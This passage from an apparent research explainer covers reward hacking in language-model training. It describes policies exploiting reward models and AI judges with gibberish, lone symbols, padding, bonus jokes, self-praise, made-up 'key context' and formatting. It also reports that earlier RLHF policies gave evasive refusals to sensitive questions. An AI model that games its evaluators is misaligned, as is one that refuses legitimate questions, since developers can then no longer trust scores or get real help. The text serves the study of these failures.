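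Weak optimization would probably miss the flaw. Best-of-n with n = 16 has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of drawing a broken answer. A KL penalty helps only if it is large enough. With β = 0.1, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward still writes broken answers almost every time, because the gain of about 4 in score outweighs the penalty of 1.4. With β = 0.5, it writes them less than 1% of the time, but it writes excellent answers only 76% of the time. Fluri and colleagues proved that the mismatch can persist under this general kind of penalty.

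Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) found a similar effect for flattery in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Even if answers that correct a user's false belief score higher on average than answers that endorse it, strong optimization can increase endorsement. This happens when rare endorsements receive extremely high scores, which come to outweigh the averages.

These results show what can happen, but not how often. When a reward model misjudges unusual text, it may just as well score it too low, which does little damage because the policy then avoids that text. But the policy can exploit the reward model if just one kind of text scores far too high, and there are innumerable kinds. Experiments also show that a reward model's accuracy is an unreliable guide to how well the policy will perform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two,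 and found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

Raters' mistakes are a separate problem from error–regret mismatch. If people approve a false argument because it is convincing, a reward model that scores it highly has made no error when measured against their choices, no matter how common such arguments are in the data.

### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

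In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues propose a single explanation for all these failures, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Let z stand for everything that matters about an answer, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. Developers want to score answers with r* = f(z), which takes all of z into account, but they have only a simpler evaluator, e = C(z), where C compresses z and loses information. As a result, some different answers receive the same score. In the survey's example, a flawed evaluator might score a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally.

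Wang and colleagues hypothesize that reward hacking has three causes. Compression creates blind spots in the evaluator, optimization pushes the policy into them, and the policy and evaluator then adapt to each other in ways that can preserve them. They also sort exploits by target, which can be surface features (such as length), the reasoning behind an answer, the evaluator's biases, or the tools and tests around the model.

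A learned reward model can give a careful answer and a careless imitation the same score. The reward then does not favor the careful answer, and the imitation is usually easier to produce. A policy can therefore stop doing the work a task requires even if the reward model ranks good and bad style correctly, and without producing strange text. The same problem arises with human feedback, AI feedback and programs that check only a final answer. One possible remedy is to give the evaluator the information it lacks, such as the steps of an argument.

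Other parts of the hypothesis mostly give new names to known problems. "Optimization amplification" is Goodhart's law with a reward model as the measure. "Compression" groups together raters' biases, scarce data, limited capacity and distribution shift, although these have different causes and need different responses. Raters' shared liking for flattery, for example, is a bias that the reward model may have learned accurately, not information it lost.

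Compression into one number does not cause harm by itself. The true objective, r* in the survey's notation, is also a single number, and many different answers must share a value of it. Harm arises only when the evaluator gives the same score to answers that r* scores differently, or ranks them in the wrong order. The hypothesis provides no way to measure this loss in advance, or to predict how much optimization a given evaluator can withstand.

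Wang and colleagues also argue that reward hacking becomes worse as models become more capable. Gao and colleagues compared two policy sizes and found that both overoptimized by about the same amount. This result does not support the claim, but two sizes are too few to refute it. Adaptation between policy and evaluator cannot explain failures where researchers froze the reward model before training, including the worst of the Atari failures. For now, the hypothesis is more useful for organizing known failures than for making predictions.

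### What made the early reward models weak

The reward models of 2019 were small and had limited knowledge. Ziegler and colleagues built theirs from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, which often got facts wrong in its own summaries and was poorly equipped to check facts in other summaries. The classifier that rewarded the cheerful gibberish was a small six-layer network trained on Amazon reviews. People write those reviews to be understood, so the classifier was presumably never trained to recognize a string of disconnected words.

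The policy also produced far more text than people could judge. Ziegler and colleagues tried to strengthen the reward model by having it share a network with the policy, so that it would benefit from what the policy learned. Their attempt failed because the reward model had so much less data than the policy that it overfitted.

Quality control in Ziegler and colleagues' study had a weakness that grew during training. The labeling company, Scale AI, mixed in test questions with known answers to identify careless workers. These questions used outputs from the original model, so as the policy changed, workers could have told them apart from the rest. Labels also went straight into training, so the reward model might already have learned from a poor worker's choices by the time the company identified that worker. The team concluded that data quality was the main limit on their results.

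Stiennon and colleagues corrected many of these faults a year later. They used larger reward models and paid labelers by the hour. Before comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down what they understood from each one without seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post would miss. The data were still narrow, since about two thirds of the posts concerned relationships and every summary was short.

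Some of these weaknesses were specific to their time, but making reward models larger has not been enough to remove the rest. *HARVE* (2026) reports tests of eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one was good and the other was altered to exploit a known weakness. The average rate at which a model scored the good answer higher ranged from 68% to 84%. Every model did poorly in at least one category, and one chose correctly in only 21% of pairs in its worst reported category. In most categories, the largest model did worse than several models less than half its size.

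## AI judges as the source of reward

An AI judge avoids some weaknesses of human feedback. It can read a long passage in seconds, and *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) put the cost of an AI comparison at about five cents, a fifteenth of what a human one costs. But the judge is a language model trained on human writing, and usually on human preferences too, so it can share people's tendency to favor long answers and answers that agree with them. It can also make mistakes that no attentive person would make, such as accepting nonsense as the solution to a math problem.

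### AI comparisons in place of human ones

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept the reward model of ordinary RLHF and changed only part of its training data. People supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, and a language model supplied 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness. For each harmlessness comparison, the language model compared two answers under a written principle, and the probabilities it gave them became the label.

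Crowdworkers rated the resulting policies much more harmless than policies trained only on human feedback. But policies trained for too long became overly harsh, or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to provocative prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy firmly rejected the idea, then told the user that it was normal to wonder and that they were "worthy exactly as you are". The researchers describe this as an effect of Goodhart's law but do not trace it to a particular fault. One plausible cause is that a kind sentence made almost any answer look less harmful, so the policy could raise its score by adding one everywhere.

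This stock phrase replaced replies like "I can't answer that", which Anthropic's earlier policies, trained on human comparisons, often gave to sensitive questions. The researchers suspect their own instructions caused this evasiveness, because they had asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless answer, and a refusal is harmless. The policies trained on AI comparisons were almost never evasive.

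To reduce the harshness, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers. They also used 16 principles to produce the labels, which made the reward model's scores more robust. When the feedback model reasoned in writing before it chose, its probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which worked better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 99% trains the reward model to score the preferred answer 4.6 points higher, while a label of 60% trains it towards a gap of only 0.4. The limit keeps the order of the answers but greatly reduces the reward the policy can gain from an extreme one. The researchers describe the benefits of these changes as qualitative.

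AI comparisons can substitute well for human ones overall. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) found that policies trained on either performed about equally well. But AI labelers have their own biases. *HRLAIF* (2024) notes that swapping the order of two answers can change an AI model's choice, and that AI labels match people's choices well on some kinds of prompt and poorly on others.

The order effect is less dangerous than the bias toward length. Developers can run each comparison in both orders, and a policy cannot exploit the effect because it does not control which answer comes first. But a policy can exploit a labeler's preference for length by writing longer answers, and *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* warns that this preference can produce policies that write far more than they need to. A single AI labeler is also likely to misjudge similar pairs in the same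 way, so its errors do not average out as random disagreement between people does.

### A model that judges itself

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used one model as both policy and judge. The researchers first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 good answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them from 0 to 5. The best and worst answers formed a pair for DPO training, and the trained model repeated the process.

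The average length of the model's answers rose from 1,092 before any self-grading to 1,552 after one round and 2,552 after two. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The researchers acknowledge that length may have contributed to these gains, and they leave open whether reward hacking can occur in their method. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred those from later versions more often. This makes it less likely that the improvement existed only in GPT-4's grades, but people also favor longer answers, and the comparison did not control for length.

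A model that judges itself inherits the biases in the human examples it starts from. The judge also has the same gaps in its knowledge as the policy, so if the model has learned something false, it may write the falsehood and then approve it. The gains were smallest in mathematics and reasoning, which fits this concern, although the researchers mainly attribute this to their choice of prompts.

The judge's agreement with human preferences depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. When the prompt told the model to award points one at a time for qualities like relevance and coverage, its grades matched human preferences on 65.1% of pairs, before any training in grading. With a prompt that described five levels of quality, they matched on 26.6%, probably because many answers tied. A follow-up, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), also trained the model's judging and added a control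 on length. Simply filtering out long answers lowered the model's win rates.

### A judge that grades each output

The forum post *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1* describes a small experiment in which an LLM judge supplied the reward directly. Its author used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write jokes, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded them. At first GPT-4.1 only rated how funny each joke was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the policy kept repeating classic jokes. The author then wrote a more detailed rubric that also rewarded originality, and the policy began to write absurd jokes. It learned to append "bonus jokes", which GPT-4.1 graded generously. The author disagreed with the scores for one joke, which had a bonus joke about a tiny alien spaceship and earned 6 out of 10 for humor and 7 for originality.

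The author decided that originality counted for too much and changed the instructions to reward only humor, while taking originality into account. The reward rose again, and two jokes tied for the top score, 9 out of 10. But GPT-4.1 seemed to have an odd bias toward jokes about people being scammed by the devil, so the author went back to an earlier checkpoint and resumed training. The policy ended up aiming for "absurd" and "oddly profound" jokes, although it had never been prompted to do so.

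Humor has no correct answer, and only the author and a few readers judged these jokes, so the experiment can't establish how much worse they became. The bonus jokes are a familiar kind of padding, since a second joke gives the judge something else to like. The preference for devil jokes is more likely a quirk of this judge. Prompting also affected the grades, though not reliably. One reader asked Claude to grade the final joke and got 6 out of 10, then got 3 after saying that some of the jokes would be bad and asking for complete honesty. Another reader tried this and still got 7.

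Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, described a much stranger failure to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025). They were discussing why developers usually reward a policy for its final answer and not for each step of its work. A program can check a final answer against the correct one, but it is not obvious how to give credit for a partial solution, so many laboratories try using an LLM judge.

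Karpathy recalled a training run in which an AI judge graded a model's solutions to math problems. Training went very well at first, and then the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score. When the researchers read the model's solutions, they found that they began reasonably, with something like two plus three, and then turned into nonsense such as "dhdhdhdh". The judge had rated these solutions correct with 100% confidence.

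Karpathy attributes this to distribution shift. No such string had appeared in the judge's training data, and a model with billions of parameters will badly misjudge some unfamiliar inputs. Patel suggested that the policy was learning prompt injection, in which text contains instructions meant to take control of the model that reads it. Karpathy thought that description was "way too fancy". The solutions were obviously wrong, but the judge scored them as excellent. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

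Karpathy argued that adding "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training data with a reward of zero only produces a new judge with other adversarial examples, because there are infinitely many. He thought repeating the process would probably make them harder to find, but he was not sure. He concluded that developers can train against an LLM judge for perhaps 10 or 20 steps, but not for 100 or 1,000.

Karpathy was speaking from memory and did not name the models or give any measurements. His argument about retraining is plausible, but it doesn't show that every judge will fail in practice. A retrained judge may well accept other nonsense, but training can reinforce only what the policy writes, and the policy may never write that nonsense. The limit of 10 or 20 steps is also too pessimistic as a general rule, since some judges in published experiments have lasted hundreds of steps.

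### A judge with a written rubric

A rubric replaces one broad question with many narrow ones. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. A judge decided whether each answer met each criterion in the rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

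With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's grades improved much less and then leveled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly accepted criteria that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

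The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria into three groups of similar size. The judge had accepted part of a criterion as the whole, assumed something the answer never stated, or accepted a related but different point. For example, if a criterion asks for a drug and its dose, and the judge accepts the drug alone, the policy gets no extra reward for adding the dose. A hurried person could make the same mistakes. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of them as gpt-oss-120b, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions.

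A rubric can also mislead a judge that applies it correctly. Even when the policy was trained with the stronger judge, graders that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while graders without it preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The gains were concentrated in criteria that an answer meets by including particular content. An answer can meet more of these criteria by making more claims, and it loses no points for a false claim that no criterion covers.

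Real judges have several biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted biases one at a time. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary rubric grade whenever an answer had a chosen feature, which could be particular words, a blessing, a certain format or praise for itself. They tested each bias on two tasks, and six of the eight combinations led to reward hacking. On health questions, the policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 for the original model and 47.4 for a policy trained without any bonus.

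Another AI judge might have missed the damage. A policy trained for instruction following with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on a test of that skill, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. But it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark graded by a language model, with 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge happens to give high scores to the same patterns.

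### A judge with a reference answer

A judge with a reference answer only has to compare two texts, which should make its task easier, but in a conversation many different replies can be good. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a policy to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The judge compared the policy's reply with the real one and awarded up to one point each for similar meaning and for including the same information. The policy and the judge both started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model.

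The reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the policy could reason before replying, but the replies became much worse. Two people compared 100 replies from each policy with real replies, without knowing which were which. The original model had a win rate of 36.5%, while neither policy trained against the judge won a single comparison. A model trained only to imitate real replies reached 47.25%.

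The policies repeated recent turns word for word, padded their replies, reaffirmed details and asked needless questions. They also used parentheses to offer several replies at once, which gave the judge more chances to find a match. Rewarding complete information has the same weakness as the recall score in the Alibaba study of critiques, because neither penalizes extra text. The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but other tricks appeared.

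All these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. This is encouraging but limited evidence that stronger judges are harder to exploit, because the policies had been trained against the small judge. A policy trained against Claude might have found tricks that worked on Claude.

Most mathematics problems have one correct answer, so developers often use a program to check it. But programs can reject a correct answer in an unfamiliar form, such as "180 minutes" instead of "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that common checking programs almost never accepted wrong answers but rejected 14% of correct ones. The problem is greater for complicated answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that replacing a program with a strong LLM judge made little difference when answers were mostly numbers,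 but a large difference when they were complex mathematical expressions.

Huang and colleagues combined the two methods. A program checked each answer first, and a small LLM judge with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked the ones the program rejected. The policy trained this way averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for one trained with the program alone.

The researchers then fine-tuned the judge. On a fixed set of answers that the program had rejected, the share of correct answers it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. They used this judge to train a new policy. After about 450 iterations, the judge's reward rose sharply, while the gold reward, which came from GPT-4o, later fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol or long stretches of gibberish, and the judge marked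 these answers as correct. The judge had not changed during this training, but the policy had found a kind of answer that the accuracy test did not include.

Huang and colleagues tested how common the weakness was by giving several judges deliberately bad answers to 471 problems. The table shows the false-positive rates for two kinds of answer.

| Judge | Near-empty answers | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|
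| Original small judge | 23.6% | 20.8% |
| Small judge after fine-tuning | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9% | 5.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Larger judges were generally harder to fool, but a 72-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics still accepted almost a fifth of the near-empty answers. The original small judge was also easy to fool, yet the policy trained against it did not exploit this. The researchers suggest that their policy was not capable enough to do so. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows that how often a policy initially writes such answers also matters.

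The most robust judge, xVerify, gives its verdict without writing any reasoning. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They think that a judge's written reasoning gives a bad answer more opportunity to mislead it. The judges also differed in their training, so the lack of reasoning may not be the only cause of xVerify's robustness. The run is still a counterexample to Karpathy's view that a policy is almost guaranteed to find a judge's adversarial examples.

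GPT-4o served as a reliable gold reward in that study, and its judgments agreed closely with people's. But it can fail when a policy trains against it. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Jinyan Su, 2026) reports such a case from 16 training runs meant for another project. In one run, Qwen3-4B answered factual questions and GPT-4o compared its answers with the correct ones. After about 400 steps, the share of answers GPT-4o accepted jumped. In a later check on 150 questions from a different set, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the policy's answers, but only 6.7% contained the correct answer.

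The policy had learned to add headings, bullet points and sections of "key context", some of which it made up. GPT-4o's errors were consistent, since it gave at least 95% of the answers the same grade in all five repeated tests. Su then had GPT-4o reformat answers from other models without changing their content, and the share it accepted rose by 7 to 13 percentage points. This test assumes that the reformatting added no correct facts. People also like well-organized answers, so the judge may have learned this preference from them. But a person with the correct answer at hand would probably notice that a response didn't contain it.

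Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line one that asked only whether the two answers meant the same thing. The problem did not return in many later runs. But it had appeared in only one of the original 16 runs, so its absence is fairly weak evidence that the new prompt solved it.

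## How training finds a flaw and spreads it

During training, a policy receives only scores for outputs it has already written, but this is enough for it to exploit a reward model without any intent to do so. For a flaw to spread, the policy must produce a flawed output by chance, the reward model must score it above the policy's other outputs, and the training algorithm must make it more likely. The output then appears more often, receives more reward and is reinforced further. Ziegler and colleagues explain the copied sentences of 2019 this way, since GPT-2 already copied occasionally before training reinforced this behavior.

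### Where training would end up

The formula for the best policy under the penalized reward, which gave the repeated jokes earlier, shows where this process leads if training runs to completion:

π_best(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The reason for this form is simple. If one output has a higher penalized reward than another, the policy can raise its average by moving some probability from the second to the first. The move increases the penalty on the first output and reduces it on the second, so the gap narrows. At the optimum no gap remains, and every output has the same penalized reward, c:

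r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)) = c

Solving for π gives ρ(y|x) · e^((r(x, y) − c)/β), where c only scales the probabilities to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same result with calculus and describes it as the original policy tilted exponentially by the reward. Physicists call this the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

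Suppose the reference model produces a certain worthless string once in a million answers. The reward model gives all other answers the same score, but it overrates this string by 10 points, which puts it 10 points above the rest. With β = 1, the string's probability is multiplied by e^10, or about 22,000. Its weight becomes 0.022, against 1 for everything else, so the best policy produces it in about 2% of answers. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is e^20, or about 485 million. The string's weight becomes 485 against 1, so it makes up 99.8% of answers.

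The change between these two cases is abrupt. With β = 2 the string's share would be 0.015%, and it reaches one half when β is about 0.72. In general, an output with starting probability p takes over half of the answers once the reward model over-scores it by more than

β · log(1/p)

For a string with a probability of one in a million, log(1/p) is 13.8, so an error of 1.4 points is enough when β = 0.1. With β = 0.03, which Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit summaries, 0.4 points is enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.4 points means people would prefer the output only 60% of the time.

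*SAGE* (2026), a paper on reasoning in language models, proves a general limit. Suppose outputs with any reward at all have a combined starting probability of p, and the highest reward is R. The best policy can then differ from the reference model by at most

(e^(R/β) − 1) · p

of the total probability. For the string above, the limit is 2.2% when β = 1, almost exactly the true figure. When β = 0.5 it is 485, and since no policy can move more than all of its probability, the limit no longer restricts anything. *SAGE* uses the result to show that training has little leverage when successes are rare, but the same inequality limits the harm from rare flaws. Here p covers all the over-scored outputs together, so many rare flaws can matter even if each would be harmless alone.

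### Why training may never get there

The formula compares every possible output, but actual training uses only the outputs the policy samples. A GRPO run in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, described below, draws 76,800 answers. If the policy's behavior stayed the same, a string with a probability of one in a million would have about a 7% chance of appearing at all. Even one appearance may not be enough for the string to spread. If the reward for it made the string ten times as likely, another 76,800 answers would include it only about half the time.

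In Ziegler and colleagues' artificial sentiment task, the policy's reward after two million samples was also significantly below the best achievable at the same KL divergence. More training largely closed the gap.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare GRPO to natural selection. They sort outputs into kinds and derive equations for how common each kind becomes. The basic form comes from evolutionary biology:

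growth of a kind = its share × (its average score − the average score of all outputs)

During training, a kind of response that scores above average becomes more common, and one that scores below average becomes rarer. The growth is proportional to the kind's current share, so a rare kind spreads slowly at first even if its score is excellent, and a kind the policy never produces doesn't spread at all. This applies to both correct answers and exploits, so even a perfect judge doesn't help a policy that never solves a problem.

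Calculations with a single string understate the danger, though, because a flaw usually covers many strings. If a judge accepts 10,000 strings, each with a probability of one in a million, the policy writes one of them in 1% of its answers. Rewarding one output also changes the probability of others, because a neural network uses the same weights for everything it writes. A policy can therefore reach strange text gradually, through outputs that are each slightly odder and slightly better rewarded than the last. The misspelled Reddit template probably developed this way.

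### Random errors and consistent ones

A judge's random mistakes do little lasting harm as long as it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Rad and colleagues measure this with J, the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If a judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.5. Correct answers still earn more reward on average, so wrong answers disappear, though more slowly than with a perfect judge. If J is negative, wrong answers become dominant. They added artificial noise to the rewards of a model learning to write Python programs and found the predicted reversal at J = 0.

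This result assumes that the judge treats all wrong answers alike. If the judge instead accepts nearly every wrong answer of one kind, those answers earn more reward than correct ones and can spread even though J is still 0.5.

Some real graders seem to have harmless flaws. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that let some wrong programs pass and found that the share of such programs stayed flat or fell during training.

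In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted consistent errors in a program that otherwise graded decimal sums correctly. In one version, the program accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its solutions with it and mostly still calculated correctly. Its accuracy rose and then stalled, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group gets the same reward. When the word was "python", the policy wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

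Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by a pattern's conditional advantage, their term for how far above or below average a perfect grader would score the answers containing it. They repeated the experiment with many short token sequences. Patterns that were common at the start led to collapse if they accompanied bad answers and to a plateau if they accompanied good ones. Rare patterns usually had less influence. They could still spread if they accompanied good answers, but they became rarer if they accompanied bad ones.

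The grader's initial false-positive rate did not predict the outcome. In another version, the grader accepted wrong answers within a certain margin above or below the correct one, and accuracy plateaued. The researchers then had it accept near misses on only one side. This reduced the number of wrong answers it accepted, but the policies ended up worse, especially the larger one. The researchers suggest that the one-sided error systematically pushed the policy toward answers that were too high or too low.

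### Exposure: how often a flaw earns a reward

Planted errors show what a flaw can do, but a real judge has many flaws at once, and a developer would like to know which one a policy will find. Lyu and colleagues propose a measure called exposure:

exposure = the policy's rate of producing a pattern × the judge's false-positive rate on it

Multiplying this by the number of answers in a training step (256 in their experiments) gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. All exposure figures below are in this unit.

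The researchers studied 14 patterns that earlier work had found to fool judges, including lone symbols, gibberish, unsupported claims to be correct and opening phrases with no solution after them. To measure the judge's false-positive rates, they submitted an example of each pattern as the answer to 471 mathematics problems. They also sampled 4,000 answers from the policy, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, before training to measure how often it produced each pattern. The judge's verdict was the policy's only reward. A separate program checked the answers, but its results did not affect training.

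The policy rarely wrote these patterns on its own, with only 19 of 174,760 answers falling into any of the 14 groups. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have produced an exposure below 0.03, and the first pattern that a policy later exploited always had an exposure at least about 70 times higher. The researchers therefore raised the rates by what they call seeding. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version of the policy, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in a third, so its rate did not depend on how easily it fooled the judges.

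The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs with seven judges. Four judges trained policies on both hard and easy problems (24 runs), and the other three trained them on hard problems only (9 runs). The remaining 3 runs used an unseeded policy. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that kind were at least 5 percentage points above their initial share in two consecutive tests.

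In all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of a pattern's false-positive rate and its rate of production. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and the highest rate of production in only 2. In 5 runs it ranked first on neither. None of the unseeded runs led to exploitation.

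Seeding 14 patterns had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, so the researchers ran a cleaner test with only two, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one pattern was more common and the other fooled the judge more often, and they recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one run for each pair.

| Pair | Pattern | Share of policy's answers | Judge's false-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited from |
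|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| 1 | Claim of a proof, with no working | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| 2 | Lone symbol | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| 2 | Opening phrase only | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| 3 | Claim of a proof, with no working | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
| 3 | Imitation of a system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

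The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs of this kind. In the first two pairs, the more common pattern came first even though the judge accepted it less often. In the third, the less common pattern came first because the judge accepted it three times as often.

Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited within 300 steps. Above that level, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time before exploitation began, from about 140 steps at an exposure of 2 to about 70 at 4. By the time it was exploited, each pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards. These figures suggest that a flaw becomes visible after a roughly fixed number of rewards, whichever pattern earns them.

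Exposure had a less clear advantage over the false-positive rate alone in predicting whether a policy would exploit a pattern at all. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranked a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the false-positive rate.

The researchers controlled how often the policy wrote each pattern instead of relying on natural variation, which strengthens the evidence. But they tested only one policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, for 300 steps, on problems whose answers are whole numbers. They had also planted all the patterns themselves. A larger policy or a longer run could find a flaw that nobody had thought to measure, so its exposure would be unknown.

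### A more accurate judge that was exploited more often

Lyu and colleagues also trained policies against Huang and colleagues' small mathematics judge, using both the original and the fine-tuned version that a policy had exploited. The fine-tuned judge was again more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% compared with 93.3%). On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three.

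Accuracy on ordinary answers reveals little here because those answers almost never contain the patterns. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original judge. It accepted an opening phrase with no solution on 61%, compared with 37% for the original. Both judges were used to train the same three starting policies, so the difference here cannot be explained by Huang and colleagues' suggestion that their policy was not capable enough to exploit the original judge.

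A judge can also be sound except for a single flaw. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model released in 2026, accepted essentially only one of the 14 patterns, but did so on 85% of problems. The researchers correctly predicted that nothing would happen in the run where they seeded this pattern at the lowest dose.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs that trained seeded policies on hard problems, and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. The original policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy one five to seven times. Some patterns did not spread on easy problems despite exposures as high as 9.4.

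The explanation lies in how GRPO scales rewards within each group. The scaled reward, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces an answer. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the 8 answers to a problem, giving each of them a reward of 1 and the rest 0. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

If the judge accepts one of eight answers, q = 1/8 and the advantage is √6.125, or 2.47. If it accepts six, q = 3/4 and the advantage is √0.292, or 0.54. The same exploit therefore receives more than four times as much reinforcement in the first group, although its reward is 1 in both. In the actual runs, the ratio was about 2.6, because vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of answers to easy ones.

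Rejected answers matter as well. Their advantage is negative, at −0.35 when q = 1/8 and −1.62 when q = 3/4. Take an exploit that the judge accepts 60% of the time. Its average advantage in the first kind of group is

0.6 × 2.47 − 0.4 × 0.35 = 1.34

and in the second kind it is

0.6 × 0.54 − 0.4 × 1.62 = −0.32

On the easy problems, training makes this exploit rarer even though the judge usually accepts it, because the judge accepts the policy's other answers even more often. A pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer in its group. This is the natural-selection rule of Rad and colleagues, with acceptance by the judge as fitness. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted the exposure measure to account for this rule, it predicted even better which patterns would be exploited.

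The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which could have affected the comparison. But the advantages differed just as much among problems from a single source.

### Later takeovers

A policy may exploit a second pattern after the first. This happened in six of Lyu and colleagues' runs, and each time the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first. In the second pair in the table, the opening phrase began to spread 10 steps after the lone symbol and had replaced it by step 300.

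Exposure before training cannot predict these takeovers, because the conditions for a pattern to spread change during training. At first, the typical answer is an honest attempt that the judge often rejects, and the pattern that collects rewards fastest spreads most. Once that pattern fills most of each group, the average acceptance rate is close to its own. Another pattern can then spread only if the judge accepts it even more often and the policy still writes it. In the first pair, the claim of a proof fooled the judge more often than the claim of authority, but it had already disappeared from the policy's answers, so it never took over.

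The researchers repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that had originally dominated, but another took its place, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. Predictions based on exposure correctly identified the first pattern to spread in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the predicted pattern did not spread because the judge accepted it only slightly more often than the average answer (30% of the time compared with 26%).

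### Biases that accompany good answers

Lyu and colleagues' patterns replace an answer, but many features that judges like, such as a friendly closing sentence, can accompany a good answer. Wang and colleagues showed how such features spread by planting biases in a rubric judge, using a testbed called CHERRL with Qwen3-4B as the policy.

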